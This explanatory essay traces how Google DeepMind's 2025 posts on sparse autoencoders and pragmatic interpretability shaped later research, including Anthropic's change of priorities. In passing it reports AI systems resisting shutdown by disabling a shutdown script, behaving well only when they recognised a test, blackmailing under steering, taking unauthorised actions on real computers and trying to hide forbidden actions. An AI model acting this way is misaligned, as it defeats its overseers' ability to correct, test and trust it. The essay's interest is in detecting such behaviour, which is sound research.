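Here x̂ is the SAE's approximation of the activations x. Each d<sub>i</sub> is the direction for one feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept, f<sub>i</sub> is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. The SAE usually has far more directions than x has entries, but only a few features are active at once.

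Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It learns its directions from a large amount of text by making a certain quantity as small as possible. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give a standard version:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term measures the error in the approximation. In the second, ‖f‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. A higher penalty produces shorter descriptions that leave out more information.

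Suppose the activations are two numbers, 3 and 4, and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for French. The SAE could describe the activations exactly as three units of dogs plus four units of questions, or as five units of French. SAE training favors the second description because it uses one direction instead of two. That doesn't prove the model was processing French, and researchers can't check directly because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses.

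An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers usually show another language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) mentions early examples such as features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

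A linear probe starts from the other end. Researchers choose a concept, collect examples with and without it, and look for weights w and an offset c such that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it isn't. Probes are cheap and easy to train, but someone has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Part of the appeal of SAEs was that they might reveal something about a model that nobody had thought to check.

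Google DeepMind's experiment compared an ordinary probe, trained on raw activations, with a sparse probe trained on a handful of SAE features.

### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that was hard without them. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, and used the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model. They classified prompts as harmful based on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused.

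The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and set aside a shifted set of 3,850 others that differed systematically from them. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and the shifted set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Both sets also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, which a probe that only reacted to alarming vocabulary would misclassify. In the training set, such a prompt might quote a dangerous request and ask only how many words it contained. In the shifted set, it might ask for synonyms of the request's main words.

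Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probes to perform better than ordinary probes under the shift. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, so it can easily fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do this.

The team scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted examples. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted examples, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

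The SAEs may have performed worse than the linear probe because they were trained on ordinary text rather than conversations. The team therefore trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. New SAEs trained entirely on chat data did no better.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on x̂, the SAE's approximation of x. Compared with a probe trained on x itself, it scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on the shifted prompts, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. The SAEs were therefore losing information that mattered mostly when the prompts changed.

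The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early run, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. They acknowledged that this was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because it gave the linear probe better data too, but thought they could probably have found the clues in other ways.

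It is unclear why the sparse probes performed worse. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even sparse probes on a perfect SAE might have performed worse.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research "for the moment". They planned to study instead how training changes a model, models deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason before answering. They still considered SAEs useful for investigating mysterious behaviour, but no longer thought that a little more work on them would make models easy to understand. They also speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in the method.

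Smith and colleagues also advised researchers still working on SAEs to study specific faults. They thought too much research had tried to reduce the error for a given number of active features. One known fault is feature absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with S might fail to activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature activates instead. They thought a recent variant called the Matryoshka SAE had made substantial progress on this. They also suggested reducing the compute needed to train SAEs, and said they might return to the subject if its main problems began to look solvable.

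A group could therefore follow the post's advice either by stopping work on SAEs or by working on them differently. This makes the post's influence hard to trace, since even a new SAE paper might be a response to it.

### Earlier negative results

The decision was partly a response to other people's research. Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own" and pointed to three other studies with negative results.

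Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes would help a researcher who already had five ordinary types of probe. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on one set of data and scored it on another. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. They then made the tasks harder by using few examples, unbalanced examples, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no overall advantage under any of these conditions.

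The researchers found several apparent advantages for SAE probes that did not hold up. For example, SAE probes seemed much better when they could use every word of a text instead of only the end, beating ordinary probes on about 20% of tasks. That figure fell to about 9% after the researchers built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text.

This paper is not independent confirmation of Google DeepMind's experiment. It shares two authors with the post, and one of them, Neel Nanda, mentored the paper's two lead authors in the research programme that produced it. He would therefore have known their findings without needing a publication.

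In the second study, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge about biological weapons by fixing the values of related SAE features. Other methods worked better. The third study, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, came mainly from Stanford and is clearer outside evidence. They tested SAEs on 500 concepts, both for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. According to Peng and colleagues, four other methods beat the SAE at detection, including a simple linear classifier and asking a language model. Asking the model to write about a concept also worked better than steering it with the SAE.

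Nanda gave more reasons in an exchange on X, which Sam Marks of Anthropic copied to the Alignment Forum. Nanda wrote that he "did *not* make such a drastic update solely off of our OOD probing work" (OOD, or out of distribution, refers to the shifted examples). He said that SAEs had turned out to have many technical faults, and that their few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people hoped, it should not have been so hard to find a use for them.

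So the other studies were a stated reason for the team's decision, and may have changed it, since the team considered its own experiment insufficient. But these were ordinary papers with negative results, not retrospectives, and the team had helped write at least one of them.

### Was it a fair test?

In the same exchange, Marks argued that the experiment had not tested the quality of SAEs. Even an SAE that broke a model's activity into perfectly understandable features might not produce better sparse probes, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. He also thought that when a linear probe outperforms an interpretability method, people should usually lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole. Someone who uses a probe only as a classifier doesn't need to understand the model, so a good enough probe makes interpretability less necessary.

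Marks preferred tests in which people read the features' descriptions and decide which to use. In his earlier work, a classifier had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies. He and his colleagues removed the features related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. He admitted, though, that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well too.

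Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about. He argued that if linear probes could do it and SAEs could not, that counted against SAEs, whether the SAEs had missed the concept or the model didn't have it. He would have been happy with a slightly worse score from SAEs, but the gap was large. Arthur Conmy, who also co-wrote the post, agreed with most of Marks's points. He said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work.

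A LessWrong reader made a related objection, imagining that the model had its own concept of harm, "schmarmful intent", which nearly matched the human one. An SAE that found this concept would perform worse than a probe trained on human labels, even though the model's concept might be more useful for predicting what the model would do. The reader suggested testing whether SAE features could predict a refusal instead. Peng and colleagues later argued similarly that a probe on the raw activations has access to all the information in them, whereas the SAE's approximation has already lost some of it.

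These objections are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a general test of SAEs. They matter less to the team's decision, which also relied on the lack of convincing successes elsewhere. Marks conceded that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably needed to change their minds. He had never expected such a list, and thought that if interpretability was going to help, a rough understanding should already be useful.

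### A turning point for other people

The best evidence that the post changed opinions comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher who disagreed with the change. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he recalls that his colleagues were especially excited about SAEs in 2024. By the time he wrote the piece, people were telling him that SAEs didn't work and implying that he should study something else. He thought Google DeepMind's announcement had been the "inflection point".

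Garriga-Alonso called this an overcorrection. He admitted that SAEs had not helped his own research at all. But he thought finding the concepts a model uses was the only way to understand it fully, and SAEs were the best attempt at this so far. He suggested several improvements, including using earlier words to help choose which features should be active. The post evidently didn't persuade him to give up on SAEs.

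He also remembered the announcement as more drastic than it was. He recalled that the team was stopping work on SAEs and moving to probes, but Smith and colleagues had said they were not committed to giving up SAEs and had listed other projects to pursue. Some readers of MIRI's 2020 report had made a similar mistake. If a researcher abandoned SAEs after hearing only a short version of the post, the post would still have caused that decision.

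Garriga-Alonso doesn't name anyone who did this, however, and he lists other causes of the disappointment. SAEs reconstructed activations imperfectly, and a well-known group had already turned to other work. Heap and colleagues had also found that SAEs trained on a model with random weights seemed to produce features about as easy to describe as those from a trained model, which suggested that a convincing description was weak evidence of understanding.

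Lee Sharkey led that group. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces him as best known for his early work on SAEs. At Apollo Research, he and his colleagues switched from studying a network's activations to studying its weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it computes. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights into components that add up to the original network. They tried to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few as possible for any one input. A component can span several layers, which an ordinary SAE has difficulty capturing because it takes activations from only one place in the network.

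Sharkey announced this work on 25 January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's post, so the post cannot have caused his change of direction. Any influence more likely ran the other way, since Smith and colleagues referred their readers to a survey by Sharkey and others for more of the problems with SAEs. By June 2025 Sharkey had moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company, and he was still publishing on the weights of language models in May 2026. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* presents a later version of the method as a way to address the limitations of SAEs, so anyone who dated the change from that interview could credit it to the wrong group.

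Google DeepMind's researchers also shared their opinion outside the post, so a student might have learned it from Nanda without reading the post. Nanda mentors many newcomers to interpretability, and Garriga-Alonso gives him much of the credit for the original enthusiasm about SAEs. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". In the talk *White-box Methods for AI Control*, he said the field should not abandon SAEs, but he wanted much less research that took their value for granted.

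### Repairing the method

Many researchers kept working on SAEs. *FaithfulSAE* (2025), which appeared about three months after the post, cites it but proposes a way to train better SAEs without outside data. Two 2026 papers also cite the post. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether SAEs can beat random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines the tests that researchers use to compare SAEs. Both papers fit Smith and colleagues' advice to study the method's limitations, but a citation doesn't show that the advice prompted the research. Garriga-Alonso's mention of random networks shows that such doubts were already circulating.

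*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) responds more directly to Kantamneni and colleagues, offering an explanation for their poor results on shifted data. An SAE uses the same quick calculation for every input to determine which features are active, while an older method called sparse coding searches for the best combination for each input separately. In a small artificial example, sparse coding recovered familiar concepts when they appeared in a new combination. SAEs failed to do so, even if the researchers had given them the right answers in training. The paper recommends improving this approach "rather than abandoning sparse coding for linear probes", and argues that linear probes can fail on shifted data too.

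This is a good example of a negative result that helped shape other researchers' research question. But the result came from a paper, and those researchers didn't need to know that the DeepMind team had decided to work less on SAEs.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts that simple probes often match or beat SAE features when labelled examples are available. It argues that the clearest advantage of SAEs is finding features without labels, and tries to make those features more stable. Smith and colleagues' post had singled out Matryoshka SAEs as promising, but the paper bases its cautious view of the field on SAEBench, a set of tests that compares many kinds of SAE with simpler methods. There was enough reason to start the project without the post.

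Research on SAEs continued after the post, though the post may have discouraged some people. In October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) drew on recent work that used SAEs to study how models follow instructions and search for documents, and on several attempts to make training more efficient.

The DeepMind team itself kept making SAEs. McDougall and colleagues, all six of whom had also signed the March post, trained a large new collection for all five sizes of the Gemma 3 model, with and without chat training. The collection also included transcoders, which imitate what part of a network computes instead of just describing its activations. They said they were responding to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had lowered the priority of fundamental research on such tools,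 but hoped these would be useful to others.

The new SAEs used several ideas from the March post. The team trained the chat versions by adapting existing SAEs to conversations, used a form of Matryoshka training, and penalised features that were active too often. So the experiments affected how the team built SAEs even after improving them was no longer a main goal. Releasing the tools also made SAE research easier for other groups, which might have offset some of the discouragement from the negative results.

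### Anthropic's different experience

Anthropic, which had helped popularize SAEs, continued to use them. In its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers wrote that SAEs had "become a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". They would find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, see which features were active, and use those features to investigate further. Some features indicated distress, for instance, or that the model was aware of being tested.

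They complained that SAEs produced too much to read. An SAE analyses each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about grammar or the particular words used. So the researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn and trained an SAE on the averages.

In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's most active feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. That is much closer to what an investigator would want to know.

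In a larger comparison, another model used only a list of features to identify the right turn from a set of ten. It was correct 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the averaged ones. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. The researchers did not compare either SAE with a linear probe, so these results don't contradict Google DeepMind's. They concern the exploratory use that Smith and colleagues had also thought worthwhile.

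Anthropic had also changed its methods, but probably not because of the post. In the exchange on X, Conmy mentioned that Anthropic had published its work on cross-layer transcoders, which connect features in different parts of a network, that same day. The research must have begun well before anyone there could have read the post.

### Groups that named the post

Peng and colleagues gave the most direct defence of SAEs. They cited Google DeepMind's decision as an example of the pessimism that followed the negative results, and argued that people had drawn too broad a conclusion from those results. Researchers had mostly tested SAEs on concepts they had specified in advance. In their view, SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, for example when a researcher wants to know what makes people click on a headline. An SAE can list thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher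 can check which ones predict clicks.

This is close to Nanda's view that the best applications of SAEs were in discovery. The disagreement is mostly about how much research those applications justify. The post gave Peng and colleagues something to argue against, but they had an interest in defending SAEs anyway, because Rajiv Movva, one of the two lead authors, had led the headline research.

Critics of interpretability used the decision for the opposite purpose. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) opens with the decision and argues for spending less on the whole attempt to reverse-engineer AI systems. It lists several earlier disappointments, including pictures meant to show what a neuron detects and maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model. Its argument goes well beyond the post, in which the DeepMind researchers still considered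 it crucial to interpret the concepts in a model's activations. The writer, who favoured a rival approach, had been pointing out the limits of interpretability for years and used the decision as a new example.

The post therefore clearly counts as a mention. It counts only weakly as a stated reason, because the people who cited it were arguing about what the field should do and already had other grounds for their positions. No group outside Google DeepMind is on record as dropping SAEs because of it. Garriga-Alonso's account makes it likely that the post put some individuals off the method, but they could also have read the papers behind it or heard the same advice from Nanda, so the account doesn't establish that the post changed a decision.

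## Google DeepMind's call for pragmatic interpretability and Anthropic's later shift

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of one tool. By December it had given up its larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Eight researchers explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, and called on others to join them in more practical research. Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. But DeepMind's main example was something Anthropic had already done, so the order of the announcements doesn't reliably show who influenced whom.

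### Proxy tasks

Complete reverse-engineering would mean explaining everything a network does in terms of its internal parts. The team had hoped this would eventually help make powerful AI safe, but in practice it had mostly worked on getting closer to a complete explanation. It now wanted researchers to start from a safety problem, choose a "North Star" (a goal that would help solve the problem) and measure progress on a proxy task, a test they can run on today's models.

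Researchers who worry that a future AI system will hide its real goals can't study that system yet, but they can train a current model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues to discover it. Sam Marks and others at Anthropic had done this. The Google DeepMind team thought a proxy task was good if success at it would convince researchers that they were closer to their North Star. A bad task could mislead them by giving a perfect score to a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" and might miss a careful liar.

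The team wanted such tests because of its experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, mainly trying to reduce their approximation error. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team thought it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, and far more from practical tests like those it reported in March. The post counts as a retrospective because it describes these mistakes, although most of it is advice.

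Much of the team's advice was about avoiding wasted time. Researchers should first try quick methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They could follow their curiosity for a fixed period (the team's own target was two weeks), but then had to find a proxy task to check their discovery. If they couldn't find one, they should normally move on.

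In one of the team's investigations, simple methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

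### A model that recognised its tests

The main example came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

Lindsey's team responded with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. In a simple version, researchers give the model two prompts, one that resembles a test and one that resembles real use, and record the activations h for each. The difference gives a direction v, which they then subtract, with some strength α, whenever the model runs:

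$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

This partly suppressed the awareness of being tested, and Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Google DeepMind drew several lessons from this. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs had not beaten it despite years of work. Lindsey's team had succeeded with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The problem also suited people used to working with a model's internals, because the obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, which is difficult when the model can recognise text written by another language model.

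The 8% is less reliable than the 0%. The direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests. If so, subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team thought this unlikely but important to check. Several other directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so the result depended on which direction the researchers chose.

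Lindsey also worked more loosely than DeepMind recommended. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thought his group could work this way because it had good judgement and early access to new models, but doubted that many of its own readers were in the same position.

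### Would Newton have had a proxy task?

Richard Ngo objected in the comments to the whole style of argument, because he thought that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and what would produce results within ten years would steer people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, while considering only plans that might work in a decade. He also had the impression that much of the AI safety field had given up on fundamental progress, and worried that newcomers would do so before they knew what they were giving up.

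Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from incremental work, which Ngo had called "marginalist". Shah thought that monitoring a model's chain of thought, controlling untrustworthy systems and several similar approaches could each decide whether a catastrophe happens. He added that people might not know in advance that they had done enough.

Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it to conflate two complaints. One was about work whose main effect is political, such as frightening demonstrations, and the other was about engineering that tries to make models safer without discovering anything fundamental about intelligence. He thought ambitious interpretability had been an attempt at science, while the pragmatic kind was nominally engineering and might drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.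 Shah pointed out that "engineering" in Ngo's sense included much of what most people call science. At the end, Ngo still trusted only principled research to be reliably beneficial, whereas Shah expected the engineering to reduce risk substantially on the whole.

Another commenter asked whether curiosity deserved such praise, since it had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worried everyone.

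The DeepMind team had expected the objection about breakthroughs and thought it might be correct. Its members disagreed about how much undirected science the field needed. But they expected too many people to choose curiosity-driven work, because researchers tend to enjoy it, so they argued that one more researcher would usually do more good by being pragmatic. This argument is compatible with Ngo's point about Newton, but it depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work. That is hard to estimate, and the team admitted it couldn't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

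David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded to the post at a workshop that December, at the organisers' request. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compared the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, which had a very practical product in spectacles. Galileo used the same craft to build a telescope, impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships, and then turned it to the sky, where it had no such practical use. Bau valued the practical work, but wanted researchers also to ask what thinking is, now that AI gives them a second example of it that they can take apart.

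A reader objected that Galileo looked at Jupiter because he was already trying to settle deep questions about the universe. Bau agreed and rewrote a paragraph. The change brings his view a little closer to that of the DeepMind team, which also wanted curiosity to have some direction, though he would still allow questions with no practical use.

Other criticism was about the proxies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the change but warns that the harder people optimise for a proxy, the more it tends to drift from the real goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't look inside the model. On this view, the research that continues will be whatever wins those comparisons, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

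One commenter liked the new direction but doubted that the behaviour of current models was a good guide to future ones. For example, researchers can extract secrets from a model by forcing its answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is", but this works well now partly because current models don't resist it. The commenter preferred to study models deliberately trained to be more wary. One of the post's authors replied that such models were good for testing a narrow prediction, but that people exploring them freely might discover only their artificial quirks. Neither side could show which kind of test would better predict what future systems will do.

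### "Most people pivot quietly"

A longtime critic of interpretability thanked Nanda for the post and said, "Most people pivot quietly." The critic had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems and considered the outcome entirely foreseeable.

If the remark is right, published retrospectives are a small and unusual sample of the occasions on which groups change their minds.

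Another commenter had made the same move almost a year earlier and announced it in a post called *Why I'm moving from mechanistic to prosaic interpretability*. The commenter already believed the ambitious version wasn't working but had found it hard to convey more than a general sense of this, and was glad that DeepMind had made the case in detail.

A mistaken public announcement can also do harm. Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher whom the DeepMind team named as an influence, described this danger in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He had seen language generation go from a niche topic to the centre of AI, and reinforcement learning go from deeply unfashionable to extremely popular, apparently overnight. He was therefore reluctant to dismiss a whole area, since he might steer people away from something that turned out to matter.

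### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the DeepMind post, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the older aim was still viable. He was giving his personal opinion, and both Nanda and Lindsey had commented on his drafts.

Gao compared understanding a network with using a debugger. A programmer looking for a fault can make the program print messages as it runs, but each gives only a small clue. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program, and often reveals that several of her assumptions were wrong. Seeing inside would matter most with a scheming model, because its behaviour could have either an innocent or a sinister explanation.

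Gao's other main reason was that future AI will probably look very different from current models. He thought many practical safety methods were like repairing software by changing settings until it works. People who do this don't know why the fix works, so they can't tell when it will stop working. He thought the users of these methods were hoping they would last long enough.

He also disputed the idea that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also propose a circuit, the set of parts responsible for a behaviour, and test whether the behaviour persists when they disable everything else. All existing methods score zero on the strictest of these tests. Gao concluded that there was plenty of progress left to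 measure, though a sceptic could see the result as a reason to try something else.

The less strict tests do show progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to finish certain sentences. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and left out a large part of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained new models with most connections fixed at zero. They could then explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they had built their models to be easy to understand. He thought it should be possible to extend the method to existing models, and hoped for a fully interpretable version of OpenAI's GPT-1.

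One reader replied that full understanding was probably impossible. An AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and fully answering even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The reader still wanted ambitious research to continue, because it might produce new tools and transfer better to future systems.

Another reader argued that pragmatic methods would eventually reach a limit. Developers who find a sign of bad behaviour inside a model will want to train the model until the sign disappears, but this may only teach the model to hide it. Researchers who understood the cause of the behaviour could fix that instead.

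Gao and the DeepMind team both wanted evidence that an explanation was correct. But Gao would accept a faithful account of a small, artificial model as progress, while the DeepMind team wanted to judge even ambitious work by whether it helped with some further task. As far as is publicly known, neither persuaded the other to change projects. OpenAI had started its work on sparse models before this exchange, and its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* called the project "a very ambitious bet".

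Research aimed at complete understanding has also continued elsewhere. DeepMind had listed superposition, in which a network supposedly packs many unrelated concepts into the same neurons, among the obstacles to reverse-engineering. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish that idea but now thinks he misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses he examined in one recent language model have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as a single job. If he is broadly right, one of DeepMind's reasons for changing direction was weaker than it seemed, though its complaint that ambitious work had not been very useful could still be valid.

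### Anthropic's update a year later

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting the networks into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also looking for new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

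Lindsey's first reason was that people working on safety now need interpretability. They have to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during both training and use, and they want to predict how further training will affect a model's alignment.

He was also worried about relying on what models write, because as models become more capable, they can do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wanted better ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

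The third reason was a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what a model had been "thinking" and what had prompted its decisions, and they had to explain their findings to the public.

Generalisation, or how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations, was also a priority. Another consideration was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already based some of its monitors on such translations, although Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

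None of these reasons refers to Google DeepMind's post. Lindsey did cite findings from another company, OpenAI, that supported his case.

### Common causes and earlier work

Lindsey knew about the post, because he had commented on a draft and described his own methods for it. But Anthropic also had good reasons to change that were unrelated to DeepMind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in another company's test environment connected them to the internet. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test. After these incidents, Anthropic would have wanted its interpretability researchers to help find out what had happened, even if nobody had written about pragmatic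 interpretability.

But the incidents can't explain how the change began. Lindsey dated it to the past year, so it had probably started before the summer. His team had steered Sonnet 4.5 even earlier, before DeepMind published its post.

Anthropic also had a promising new tool by May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to explain another model's internal activity in ordinary words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. A good reconstruction means the explanation preserved much of the information in the activity. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

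Some of this looks like what DeepMind recommended. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the tool to reduce reconstruction error, much as researchers train an SAE, but they also tested whether it helped an AI agent discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The agent could succeed without seeing that model's training data. DeepMind had criticized the earlier experiment with secret goals because people could search the training data for suspicious documents. But Marks had led that experiment and also co-wrote the new paper, so he would have known about its weaknesses without DeepMind's criticism.

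Other work connected with Anthropic followed a similar pattern. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons could be useful for safety. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. DeepMind had asked for this kind of comparison with simple alternatives, but a careful researcher might do it anyway, and Marks had argued for practical tests of interpretability before DeepMind's post.

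The two teams had different reasons. DeepMind had been pleasantly surprised by how much researchers could learn from a model's chain of thought, and recommended reading it before trying anything complicated. A year later, Anthropic was putting more effort into practical tools partly because it expected the chain of thought to become less informative. DeepMind had also wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, with particular weight on the next two to five, while Anthropic was looking 6 to 18 months ahead. If Anthropic had simply adopted DeepMind's argument, its explanation would probably have included more of it.

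### Students and colleagues

Personal contact may have spread the pragmatic approach more than the post did. Nanda gave a talk on the approach, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the post was published, and his team had been teaching it for some time. Three of the post's worked examples were projects by junior researchers the team had supervised through MATS.

In one of these, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the ordinary model it came from. The largest differences were at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The ordinary model could also correct itself reasonably well, but was bad at judging when to do so. The researchers had it write the answers, used the reasoning model to determine when it should go back, and recovered a substantial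 part of the reasoning model's performance. They had begun out of curiosity and found a practical test afterwards, as the DeepMind team now recommends.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used SAEs to study why models make things up, and found features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar, or say it didn't know the answer to an easy question. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang looked for a way to stop a model from learning a misleading clue in all its training examples, without changing the examples.

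A student who learns to work this way may do so for years without citing anything. Nanda mentored Josh Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, the two lead authors, on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Engels later co-wrote DeepMind's December post, and Kantamneni moved to Anthropic, where he became the contact for its work on translating activations into text. Kantamneni would have known from his own experiments why an interpretability tool should have to beat simple alternatives.

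Researchers also bring ideas from their earlier work. Dan Mossing, who had worked with Gao on OpenAI's sparse models, co-wrote Anthropic's May paper. So did Christina Lu, whom Lindsey had supervised through MATS on a project about the character a chatbot adopts. Five of the paper's 20 authors, including Lindsey and Marks, had given feedback on drafts of DeepMind's post. These connections gave people many chances to influence one another, but author lists can't show whether anyone did, or in which direction.

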